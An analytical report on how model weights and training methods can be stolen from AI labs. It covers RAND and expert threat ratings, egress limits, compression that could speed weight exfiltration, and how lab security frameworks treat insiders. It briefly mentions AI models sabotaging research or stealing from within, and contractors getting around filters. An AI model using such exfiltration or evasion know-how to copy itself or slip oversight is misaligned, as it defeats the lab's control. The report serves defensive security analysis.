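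Inspecting a few servers is likely to catch an attacker who altered many of them, but to miss one who altered only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab buys 1,000 servers and an attacker has altered one. Inspecting 50 at random gives a 5% chance of finding it. But if the lab waits until delivery and then picks 20 at random to hold its weights, there is only a 2% chance that the altered server is among them, and 20 is few enough for the lab to take apart.

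## Which routes reach model weights and which reach training methods

How useful a human route is depends on what the attacker wants to steal. A researcher can explain a training method in conversation, so an attacker may only need to reach the right person. Model weights are far too large to memorise or describe, so an attacker needs access to the computers that hold them and a way to get terabytes of data out.

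RAND's two studies support this distinction, but some of the experts' ratings are now out of date because AI has since become much better at hacking.

### How long each theft takes

For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored as one byte, has one terabyte of weights. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would move them in about 2.2 hours. With outgoing data limited to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days. Someone who had copied the weights to a drive could walk out with them at once.

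A training method is tiny by comparison. Half an hour of talking comes to roughly 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabytes a day | In person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days | On a drive |
| The 2,000 pages Linwei Ding took from Google | About 6 megabytes | A twentieth of a second | Under a minute | On a drive or on paper |
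| A half-hour explanation of a method | About 27 kilobytes | Almost no time | A quarter of a second | In someone's memory |

An egress limit can therefore greatly delay the theft of weights, but it does almost nothing to protect a training method. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits of this kind. It hoped eventually to tighten them until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would struggle to steal the weights unnoticed.

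But a lab can't set the limit below the traffic its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends its users about one terabyte of text a day. A limit that high would protect a one-terabyte model for only about a day. The post describes research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, on compressing a model's answers so that a lab can set a lower limit. Compression that preserves every word could extend the protection to between five and ten days. A more extreme version, in which a small model outside the protected system sends the large one yes-or-no questions, could extend it to 250 days, but this method corrected at most 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 38% on harder ones.

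An attacker also can't use the whole allowance without cutting off customers, which someone would notice. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes the similar point that the attacker would have to control a large share of outgoing traffic. An attacker who could safely use a tenth of the allowance would need ten days instead of one. A limit as low as 10 gigabytes a day is more realistic for an unreleased model than for one with millions of users.

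Each extra day spent copying out model weights gives the lab another chance to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance of detection per day. If that chance is 5% (an invented figure), a thief who needs 100 days has a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95^100). But the paper's tests on fairly small models suggest that attackers could first compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100. That would cut the 100 days to between one and six and raise the thief's chance to between 73% and 95%.

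These calculations apply only to theft over a network. A data centre technician could carry the weights out on a drive, and so might be more useful to a weight thief than a senior researcher.

### Why a lab can lock up weights but not methods

Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. They can send it questions, or even train it further, through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture, both for this reason and because many more researchers and engineers need to know the architecture.

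Engineers need to know how a training method works to improve it, so copies of it spread. A thief needs only the least protected copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Researchers also remember which experiments failed, and a rival who learns this can avoid paying to repeat them.

The more people who have access to a secret, the more likely it is that one of them is disloyal. Suppose three of a lab's 3,000 employees are disloyal, 20 can read the weights and 500 know an important training method (these numbers are invented). If disloyalty is unrelated to a person's job, there is a 2% chance that at least one disloyal employee can read the weights, but a 42% chance that at least one knows the method. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so bribing one employee may not be enough.

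Stolen weights can reveal some of the training methods behind them, and outsiders can work out some methods by watching how a released model behaves. A competitor can also copy a released model by training its own model on the released model's public outputs, which requires no intrusion.

### What a thief can do with each

Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* is an interview about RAND's 2024 study. Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, says whatever else a thief needs is "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Newer models will soon overtake a stolen one, which matters to a country competing for economic advantage. It matters much less to a thief who wants to cause harm if the stolen model is already capable enough.

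A stolen training method saves money only for someone who trains models. Suppose the method cuts computing costs by a third. A company about to spend $1 billion would save more than $300 million, while a group about to spend $1 million would save about $300,000 and still be far from a leading model. The thief also needs engineers who can adapt the method to different chips and data.

Even an efficient developer may need a lot of hardware, as the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

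Methods also lose value as others discover them or find better ones. If training efficiency triples each year, as RAND's figures suggest, a method that cuts training costs by a third is worth about four months of ordinary progress. But some methods stay useful for years, and a thief can apply them to every new model. A rival lab or a well-equipped state may therefore value a good method more than one set of weights.

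### What each route reaches

| Route | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | A login, which still leaves most of the intrusion | A login, or the method itself in conversation |
| Bribing or threatening an insider | Useful if the insider can copy the weights | Useful with almost any researcher |
| Hiring a lab's former researcher | Little, unless they took files | Whatever they remember |
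| Getting an accomplice hired | A foothold in the network | Whatever the job lets them read or hear |
| Recording meetings | At most a password or some plans | The discussion itself |
| Entering a data centre or altering its hardware | A copy on a drive, or a way around encryption | Usually little |
| Tampering with software | A foothold, but the egress limit still applies | Code and documents from laptops |
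| Using a vendor's login | Usually only use of the model | Instructions for producing training data |

Using a model is different from having its weights, because the developer can cut off access but can't disable a stolen copy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Claude Mythos Preview. The contractors could send the model requests, but nobody took its weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it. This may be the same breach as the one involving a private online forum.

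### RAND's ratings for weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers asked how likely attackers at each level, from amateurs (OC1) to the top state operations (OC5), were to succeed with each of 38 routes. They then showed the experts draft scores, invited corrections and held workshops.

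A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for the human, physical and supply chain routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Paying or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening or blackmailing an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
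| Getting an accomplice hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining a hold over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the company itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices, such as USB sticks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting past locks, alarms and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
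| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure by a country's military | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code the company builds into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that hold the company's secrets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Of these routes, only deception gives an amateur or a lone professional a good chance of success. Bribery and extortion become likely to work at OC3, the level of major criminal groups, and placing a candidate requires at least a capable state.

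The scores can overstate or understate the risk of theft. The experts imagined an average technology company with basic security, so a well-defended lab should be a harder target. They also counted any real step towards the weights as a success. A theft that took four such steps, each with a 70% chance, would succeed only 24% of the time. But each score describes a single operation. If a route has a 10% chance of working, which still scores 1, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

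The experts mostly agreed about hacking, but their answers on human, physical and supply chain routes varied widely. Most of them also commented on fewer than half of the 38 routes. The scores in the table are therefore less reliable than RAND's scores for hacking.

### The ratings for insights

In a study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes, with ratings from 20 experts. Ten of the experts met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately.

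The experts put human intelligence first, partly because employees can reveal secrets in casual conversation or at conferences. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, former employees, social engineering and software supply chain attacks. These mostly exploit the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill. The experts thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for attackers in the two lowest grades.

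Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment on looking over people's shoulders. Testers at 46 companies obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. But the testers needed only some sensitive information to succeed, and one glimpse of a screen will rarely reveal a whole training method.

The ratings have serious limits. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence attacks, only one in supply chain attacks, and only one in AI research. A different group might have ranked the threats differently. For example, some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential for defending against states.

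For each route and attacker grade, the experts answered yes or no on whether the attack was feasible. The researchers then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The score shows how many experts thought the attack was feasible, not how likely it is to work. A route would get the top score if every expert gave it a 55% chance and answered yes, and the lowest if every expert gave it a 45% chance and answered no.

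A small group also makes the scores imprecise. If 12 of 20 experts answered yes, the share in a larger group of similar experts could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, which is about one point on a five-point scale. The study doesn't publish a table of scores for individual routes, so readers can't compare its ratings with the 2024 ratings route by route.

### What AI has changed since

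AI has made older estimates of weak attackers' chances of hacking successfully too low. In 2024 RAND gave an amateur a 20–40% chance of expanding access within a network. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a hardened practice network at a cost an amateur could easily afford. RAND marked seven of its 38 routes, including social engineering, as likely to change very quickly. It didn't mark expanding access or finding zero-days, and AI has since become much better at both.

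By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating most of the operations described in a threat report from Anthropic (2026), while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had AI rebuild its tools automatically whenever security software detected them.

A lab can partly correct for this by using different columns of RAND's table for different routes. It could treat a lone criminal with good AI agents as an OC3 attacker for hacking. The same criminal still belongs in OC1 or OC2 for entering a building or getting someone hired, because AI doesn't supply a badge or a person who can pass as a genuine employee.

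Software supply chain attacks also need a higher rating. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers put a back door into about 18,000 organisations through a software update. According to Nevo, they went further in only about 200, controlling each intrusion by hand. Attackers with AI agents could exploit far more of the back doors they open.

The low bribery scores for weak attackers were doubtful even without AI. The alleged bribes in the Coinbase case were small enough for an amateur to afford. But the support workers had access to customer data, not model weights, so the case is better evidence of what a bribe costs than of how likely one is to get an attacker a model.

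The experts' warning that amateurs can exploit careless mistakes is even more convincing now that AI can search for exposed passwords and write deceptive messages with little effort. Their view that hardware tampering is hard for weak attackers still holds. The basic difference between weights and methods also remains, because it depends on file size and on how many people need to know what the files contain.

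It is less clear that human intelligence should still rank first among threats to training methods. Researchers are no less likely to reveal secrets than they were in May 2025, but an AI agent can now look for the same secrets in code, shared documents and chat logs. Network attacks may have become as great a threat as human ones, but nobody has published a new expert rating that would settle the question.

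## What labs' security frameworks require against these routes

AI labs promise clearer protection against outside hackers than against their own staff. Anthropic's main security standard explicitly doesn't cover theft by the employees best placed to steal model weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish no such exclusion, but they say little about how dangerous an insider they expect to stop. News reports suggest that labs have recently tightened access to information and facilities, though outsiders have checked very little of this.

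### What RAND's levels ask for

RAND's security levels are a benchmark for the labs' promises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures a lab would probably need at each level to protect its algorithmic insights, in addition to those that protect its model weights. They don't say which level a lab should choose.

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At SL3, a lab classifies information by sensitivity, segments its network, checks its suppliers and runs an insider-threat programme. RAND thinks leading labs could probably start on all of this today without fundamentally changing how they operate.

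SL4 and SL5 would require a lab to vet staff to government standards and restrict where researchers travel and how they communicate. Sensitive work would move to isolated facilities, shielded because computers give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing. The lab would also divide work among suppliers so that none learned too much. RAND warns that some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. It advises labs that might need them to start planning now, since buildings and vetting programmes can take years.

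The central principle from SL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information they need for their own work. It helps against most of the human routes because an engineer who is bribed, deceived or planted can give away only what they have access to.

SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND expects a lab to stop insiders, including senior researchers. But an intelligence service that recruits and directs an employee is an OC4 or OC5 attacker. A lab at SL3 might therefore stop an engineer like Linwei Ding but not one directed by an intelligence service.

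### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic bases its security promises on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, says the ASL-3 Security Standard should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling one out. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider. It also excludes roughly ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days.

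Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insider risk but excluded "sophisticated" insiders and those compromised by a state. A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access, so the promise left out many employees.

This definition doesn't depend on an insider's skill. A careless engineer with the right permissions would count as sophisticated, and a trained spy in the marketing department would count as basic unless a state had compromised them. The standard therefore covers only insiders who would first have to break into the systems that handle the weights.

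It also requires less than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop a disloyal employee with significant access. Excluding insiders who work for a state is more consistent with RAND's scale, because stopping them generally takes SL4 or SL5.

Before 14 May 2025, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after the change, the company applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. The timing made it look as though Anthropic had relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

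Critics also pointed out that the footnote might exclude many people outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres for other companies, and some of their staff can reach machines that process weights. Defenders of the policy replied that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, but the footnote doesn't include that limit. They also noted that good cloud companies build their systems so that no single employee can read a customer's data. This offers real protection, but attacks like TEE.fail are a reason not to rely on it completely against someone with physical access to the hardware.

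### Anthropic's reasons

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company thought the exclusion was acceptable. ASL-3 exists partly because a model might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic worried mainly that many people would get to use such a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets around the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so in Anthropic's view they added little to the risk.

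The standard could also apply to models that automate AI research. Anthropic mainly worried that those models would sabotage the company's work, which they could do without anyone stealing them.

The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because even if few people could steal a model, many could end up using it. One employee could post the weights online, and anyone able to rent enough computing power could then run them. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it finds it, but it can't recall a published model. Most thieves would probably keep the weights secret, since a spy wants an advantage and a criminal wants something to sell. But a single angry or idealistic employee might publish them.

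Anthropic gave a different explanation in its February 2026 risk report, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Both explanations can be true, but the first implies that Anthropic didn't need this protection, and in the risk report the company admits that it lacked it.

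### Safeguards Anthropic planned anyway

Leaving these insiders out of the standard doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores them. In October 2024 it published a plan for ASL-3 security, and said that many of the measures were already in place. Several of them make theft harder even for people with access to the weights:

- Nobody keeps permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needs access has to give a reason, use a hardware key and get approval, and the access is temporary.
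- Researchers work through tools that don't give them direct access to the weights.
- Employees have different clearance levels, which also limit who can see training techniques.
- Fake weights act as bait, so anyone who opens them reveals themselves.
- Specialists search offices for hidden recording devices.
- Outside testers simulate attacks by disloyal employees and through software suppliers.

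This list matches the human routes much better than the ASL-3 standard does. It also covers training methods, which the standard's promise about model weights leaves out. But Anthropic called the plan non-binding, so although the company may be better protected than its standard requires, it could stop searching for recording devices without breaking a formal commitment.

### What Anthropic promises now

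Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

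Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't redefine which insiders those protections cover, so the May 2025 exclusion still seems to apply.

The industry recommendations go much further. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for a model that could replace rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends the same for AI that can automate research in fields such as AI and weapons development. At that point, a lab should also be able to argue that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" couldn't use its AI to do much more catastrophic harm. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

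This standard for insiders is demanding, but it may take effect too late. It applies only when AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI seems to be making progress twice as fast. If a shielded building takes years to plan and build, a lab that waits until then won't have one in time.

Anthropic plans to rely more on monitoring at that stage. It wants "eyes on everything", meaning complete records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. This could have helped in the Ding case, where Google had a record of the uploads but nobody looked at it for more than a year. It would do less against someone who remembers a training method and describes it to someone outside work.

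The July update also limits who at Anthropic sees its complete risk reports. The company used to promise them to all employees with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the others a version with a few parts removed. It says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change reduces the number of people who could leak the information, but also the number who could notice a mistake in it.

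Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic only has to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee defending the rewrite in a personal capacity replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

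The May 2025 change partly supports the defence, because it shows how easily Anthropic could weaken even a fairly precise promise. But because the promise was precise, readers could compare two versions of a footnote and see exactly which insiders it no longer covered. A promise to make a strong argument is harder to check, so a similar change might now go unnoticed.

The policy also has no threshold for hacking ability, so it doesn't require stronger protection when a model gets better at hacking. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that hacking was still the biggest cause of changes in the company's latest risk report, including in its appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic therefore seems to be responding to better AI hackers in practice, even though its policy doesn't require it to.

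### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers insiders in principle. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which exempts employees with access to the weights.

It's less clear how strong that protection has to be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that OpenAI describes its security measures in detail for models with "High" capability but not for those in its top category, "Critical". OpenAI also doesn't say how much security would be enough, so a reader can't tell whether it promises to stop a senior researcher working for a foreign government or only a support worker copying files.

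Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a clearer target by linking dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. A model that needs SL3 should be protected against a disloyal employee, but SL2 is meant only to stop professional hackers making a moderate effort. The passage on internal use that Delaney and colleagues cite is about an AI model undermining human control, not a person stealing the model. Google DeepMind also leaves itself a lot of discretion, since much stronger security is only "recommended" for one group of very capable models.

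| Framework | Outside attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Covers most criminals and spies; excludes states that single out Anthropic | Covers employees who can't reach the systems that process weights; excludes those who can, and anyone compromised by a state |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | SL4 for the most dangerous models | Even the most privileged, once AI can automate research |
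| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered, without a clear threshold | Covered, without a clear threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Depends on the RAND level chosen for each capability | Covered from SL3 upwards |

None of the three frameworks sets as clear a target for protecting training methods as for protecting the models themselves. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a stolen dangerous model is a more direct threat than a stolen technique. But this leaves a gap in the protection of training methods, which is where human attackers are most useful.

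### What laws and agreements ask about insiders

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses these routes most directly. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", and the code counts AI models that steal or sabotage from within as insider threats. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but can do so in other ways.

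California's SB 53 is lighter. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against transfer by people inside or outside the company and how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

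Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A lab has to follow the plan it publishes, but that plan can be undemanding. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The penalty may even encourage labs to write vague plans, which are harder to violate.

Weeks of insider risk can also fall entirely between two quarterly reports. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model in April 2026. During that time, an insider could have used hacking abilities that almost nobody outside the company had.

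To fill these gaps, Delaney and colleagues propose that labs report on insiders' means, motives and opportunities. A lab would say how many people can use each model, how many can reach its weights, and how many can use versions without the usual safety filters. Those versions are especially useful to a disloyal employee. The lab would also report how it vets staff and whether employees can confidentially report that someone is pressuring them. Its testers would simulate an insider who gets help from an intelligence service.

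They suggest sending this information to regulators in confidence, because a detailed public description could show an insider how to avoid detection. That seems sensible, although the public would then have to trust regulators to read the reports carefully.

Leading US labs signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to say what the accord will require against bribery, false applicants or hidden recorders.

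### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published quotes from the framework and an explanation. Anthropic got 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have got 54%.

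The scores for security measures alone look quite different:

| Company | Score for security measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |

Amazon came first largely because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure how much a company promises in writing, not how well it protects its models. They add that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality.

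The scores are an even poorer guide to protection against insiders. Encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to decrypt the data. A lab would also lose points for not publishing how it monitors its staff, though it might have good reasons to keep that secret. The ratings for Anthropic are also out of date, because they cover its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

No company in the study scored above 50% for showing that its security measures were strong enough for the risks it had identified. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify this, and each scored 25%. Anthropic mentioned independent audits but didn't require them. OpenAI required them for models in its High category but gave no details for Critical ones.

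Other ratings give different results. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do besides writing frameworks. A lab's position in any one ranking therefore reflects the ranking method as much as the lab's security.

### What labs reportedly do

In November 2026 the Financial Times described labs taking physical security and the threat of spying more seriously. Constantin's summary of the article says OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also says OpenAI keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, under different access rules. These measures address the same weakness as in the alleged recorder case, which is that an employee can walk into a room where they have no business.

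Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building, which other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This is close to the compartmentalisation that RAND recommends, yet Meta scored only 10% for its written security measures. A company's framework can therefore be a poor guide to its security in practice.

The labs have also brought in senior people from the security services. Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. They know how foreign services recruit sources, but an adviser can't stop a theft unless the company gives its security team enough staff and authority.

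AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) draws on five people, including former OpenAI employees, who described concerns going back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

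Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, a site for storing code.

The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. A lab that relied on the size of its repository to hide important files has therefore lost some protection against both insiders and hackers.

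OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

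Both accounts could be accurate for different years. Former employees can describe only what they saw before they left, and people who quit over a disagreement may remember the worst of it. One of the five sources agreed with OpenAI that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The company also seems to have changed its priorities, since one person said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Staff had not yet found the recorder, so the move can't have been prompted by embarrassment over that case.

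Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition makes good security unlikely because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The reassignment of engineers is some evidence against this, but AsiaOne doesn't report whether it slowed any of the company's products.

The table separates what labs have promised from what they or others say is happening.

| Measure | Promised | Reported |
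|---|---|---|
| More than one person approves access to weights | Anthropic's non-binding plan from 2024 | Anthropic says it does this |
| Staff see only what they need | Anthropic's non-binding plan | OpenAI says it has restricted sensitive work; former staff describe wide access in the past |
| Restricted areas in offices | No detailed public promise | OpenAI and Meta, according to the Financial Times |
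| Monitoring staff for signs of theft | Anthropic's current policy, for when AI can automate research | Anthropic says it already monitors insider risk |
| Searches for hidden devices | Anthropic's non-binding plan | OpenAI's staff found a recorder, but it isn't clear that they were searching for one |

No outside test of any of these measures appears to have been published. Anthropic commissions another organisation to review its policy about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published every report on time without finding out whether one of its engineers could steal the model weights.

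## Whether labs should move effort towards the human routes

A lab shouldn't necessarily move money from network security to staff vetting and locked doors just because people may stay better than AI at recruiting insiders or planting recorders. AI has made hacking so cheap that the network may be a lab's biggest weakness for some time. The human routes would become the bigger danger if AI also made networks very hard to break into, but it's not clear that this has happened.

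Some measures protect against both a bribed employee and a hacker who has stolen that employee's password. These are worth adopting first, and a lab can do so before it decides whether to move effort towards the human routes.

### The argument for a shift

The case for moving effort rests partly on AI helping defenders as well as attackers. A lab can have AI agents search its code for flaws, fix them and monitor its security logs continuously, but it has no comparable fix for an engineer who is in debt or angry at their manager. If networks get harder to attack while people stay as they are, attackers will turn to people. The labs' published commitments are also weaker on insiders than on outside hackers, and RAND's experts ranked human intelligence operations as the top threat to training methods.

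This argument may be right, but it doesn't show that the tasks people do better than machines are also the easiest ways to steal from a lab. Attackers care about what each route costs and how often it works, not whether a person or a machine does the work.

### Cost per success

Suppose an attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*. An attacker who can keep trying will need 1/*p* attempts on average, so each success costs *c*/*p* on average. The attacker should choose the route with the lowest *c*/*p*. Here are two routes in three situations, with invented numbers.

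| Situation | Hacking | Recruiting an insider | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5 million at 20%, or $25 million per success | $1 million at 5%, or $20 million per success | Insider |
| AI makes attacks cheaper | $0.5 million at 20%, or $2.5 million | $20 million | Hacking |
| AI also improves defence | $0.5 million at 1%, or $50 million | $20 million | Insider |

The insider route costs the same in every row, but the main danger changes twice. In the second situation, a lab that responded to the human edge by doubling the cost of recruiting an insider, to $40 million, would achieve almost nothing, because the attacker would hack the lab for $2.5 million instead.

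With these numbers, the insider becomes the cheaper route again once the hacker's chance of success falls below 2.5%. There is good evidence that attacks have become cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardened practice network cost about $50, and Otto reports that Google expects attackers to keep using automated systems partly because of their "low barrier to entry". There is much less evidence that defenders have pushed the chance of success down to 2.5%.

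AI could also make recruiting insiders cheaper. If software did most of the searching and messaging, an approach might cost $250,000 instead of $1 million. At the same 5% chance of success, each success would cost $5 million, and recruiting an insider would be cheaper than hacking if hacking worked less than 10% of the time. So a lab could have good reason to worry more about insiders because AI had taken over some of the work of recruiting them.

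The formula works best for attackers who can try again. An intelligence service that has plenty of money but expects only one chance will care more about *p* than about *c*, so it would choose hacking in the first two situations and the insider in the third. Attackers also have different options, since a lone criminal may be unable to place an employee in a lab at any price, while a state can choose from every route in the table. The cost of an attempt should include the consequences of failure, such as an arrested recruiter or a lab that is now on its guard.

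### Where the next dollar removes the most risk

To decide where to spend, a lab needs to know how much risk each extra dollar would remove. The lab is most exposed on the attacker's cheapest route, but the risk there may be expensive to reduce.

Suppose a lab has a 6% chance each year of losing a major secret through its staff and a 4% chance of losing it over the network, and the loss would cost $2 billion. Cutting either risk by one percentage point would save an average of $20 million a year. If $10 million of extra vetting would cut the staff risk to 5%, it would save $20 million, while the same money spent on the network might cut the network risk to 2% and save $40 million. In that case the lab should improve the network first, although its staff are the larger risk.

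The next $10 million might be better spent on vetting. The easy network improvements would already have been made, and another round might cut the risk only from 2% to 1.7%. That reduction would be worth $6 million, less than it cost. A lab that has spent heavily on cybersecurity and hardly anything on insider threats may therefore have good reason to shift money towards vetting, regardless of what AI can do.

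Attackers also respond to what the lab does. If some of the hackers shut out by the better network bribed an employee instead, adding half a percentage point to the staff risk, the first network improvement would save $30 million rather than $40 million. It would still be the best choice here, but accounting for this response can reverse a closer decision. This switching is probably a bigger problem with states than with criminals, because a criminal who finds one company too difficult can attack another, while a state may want that particular lab's work.

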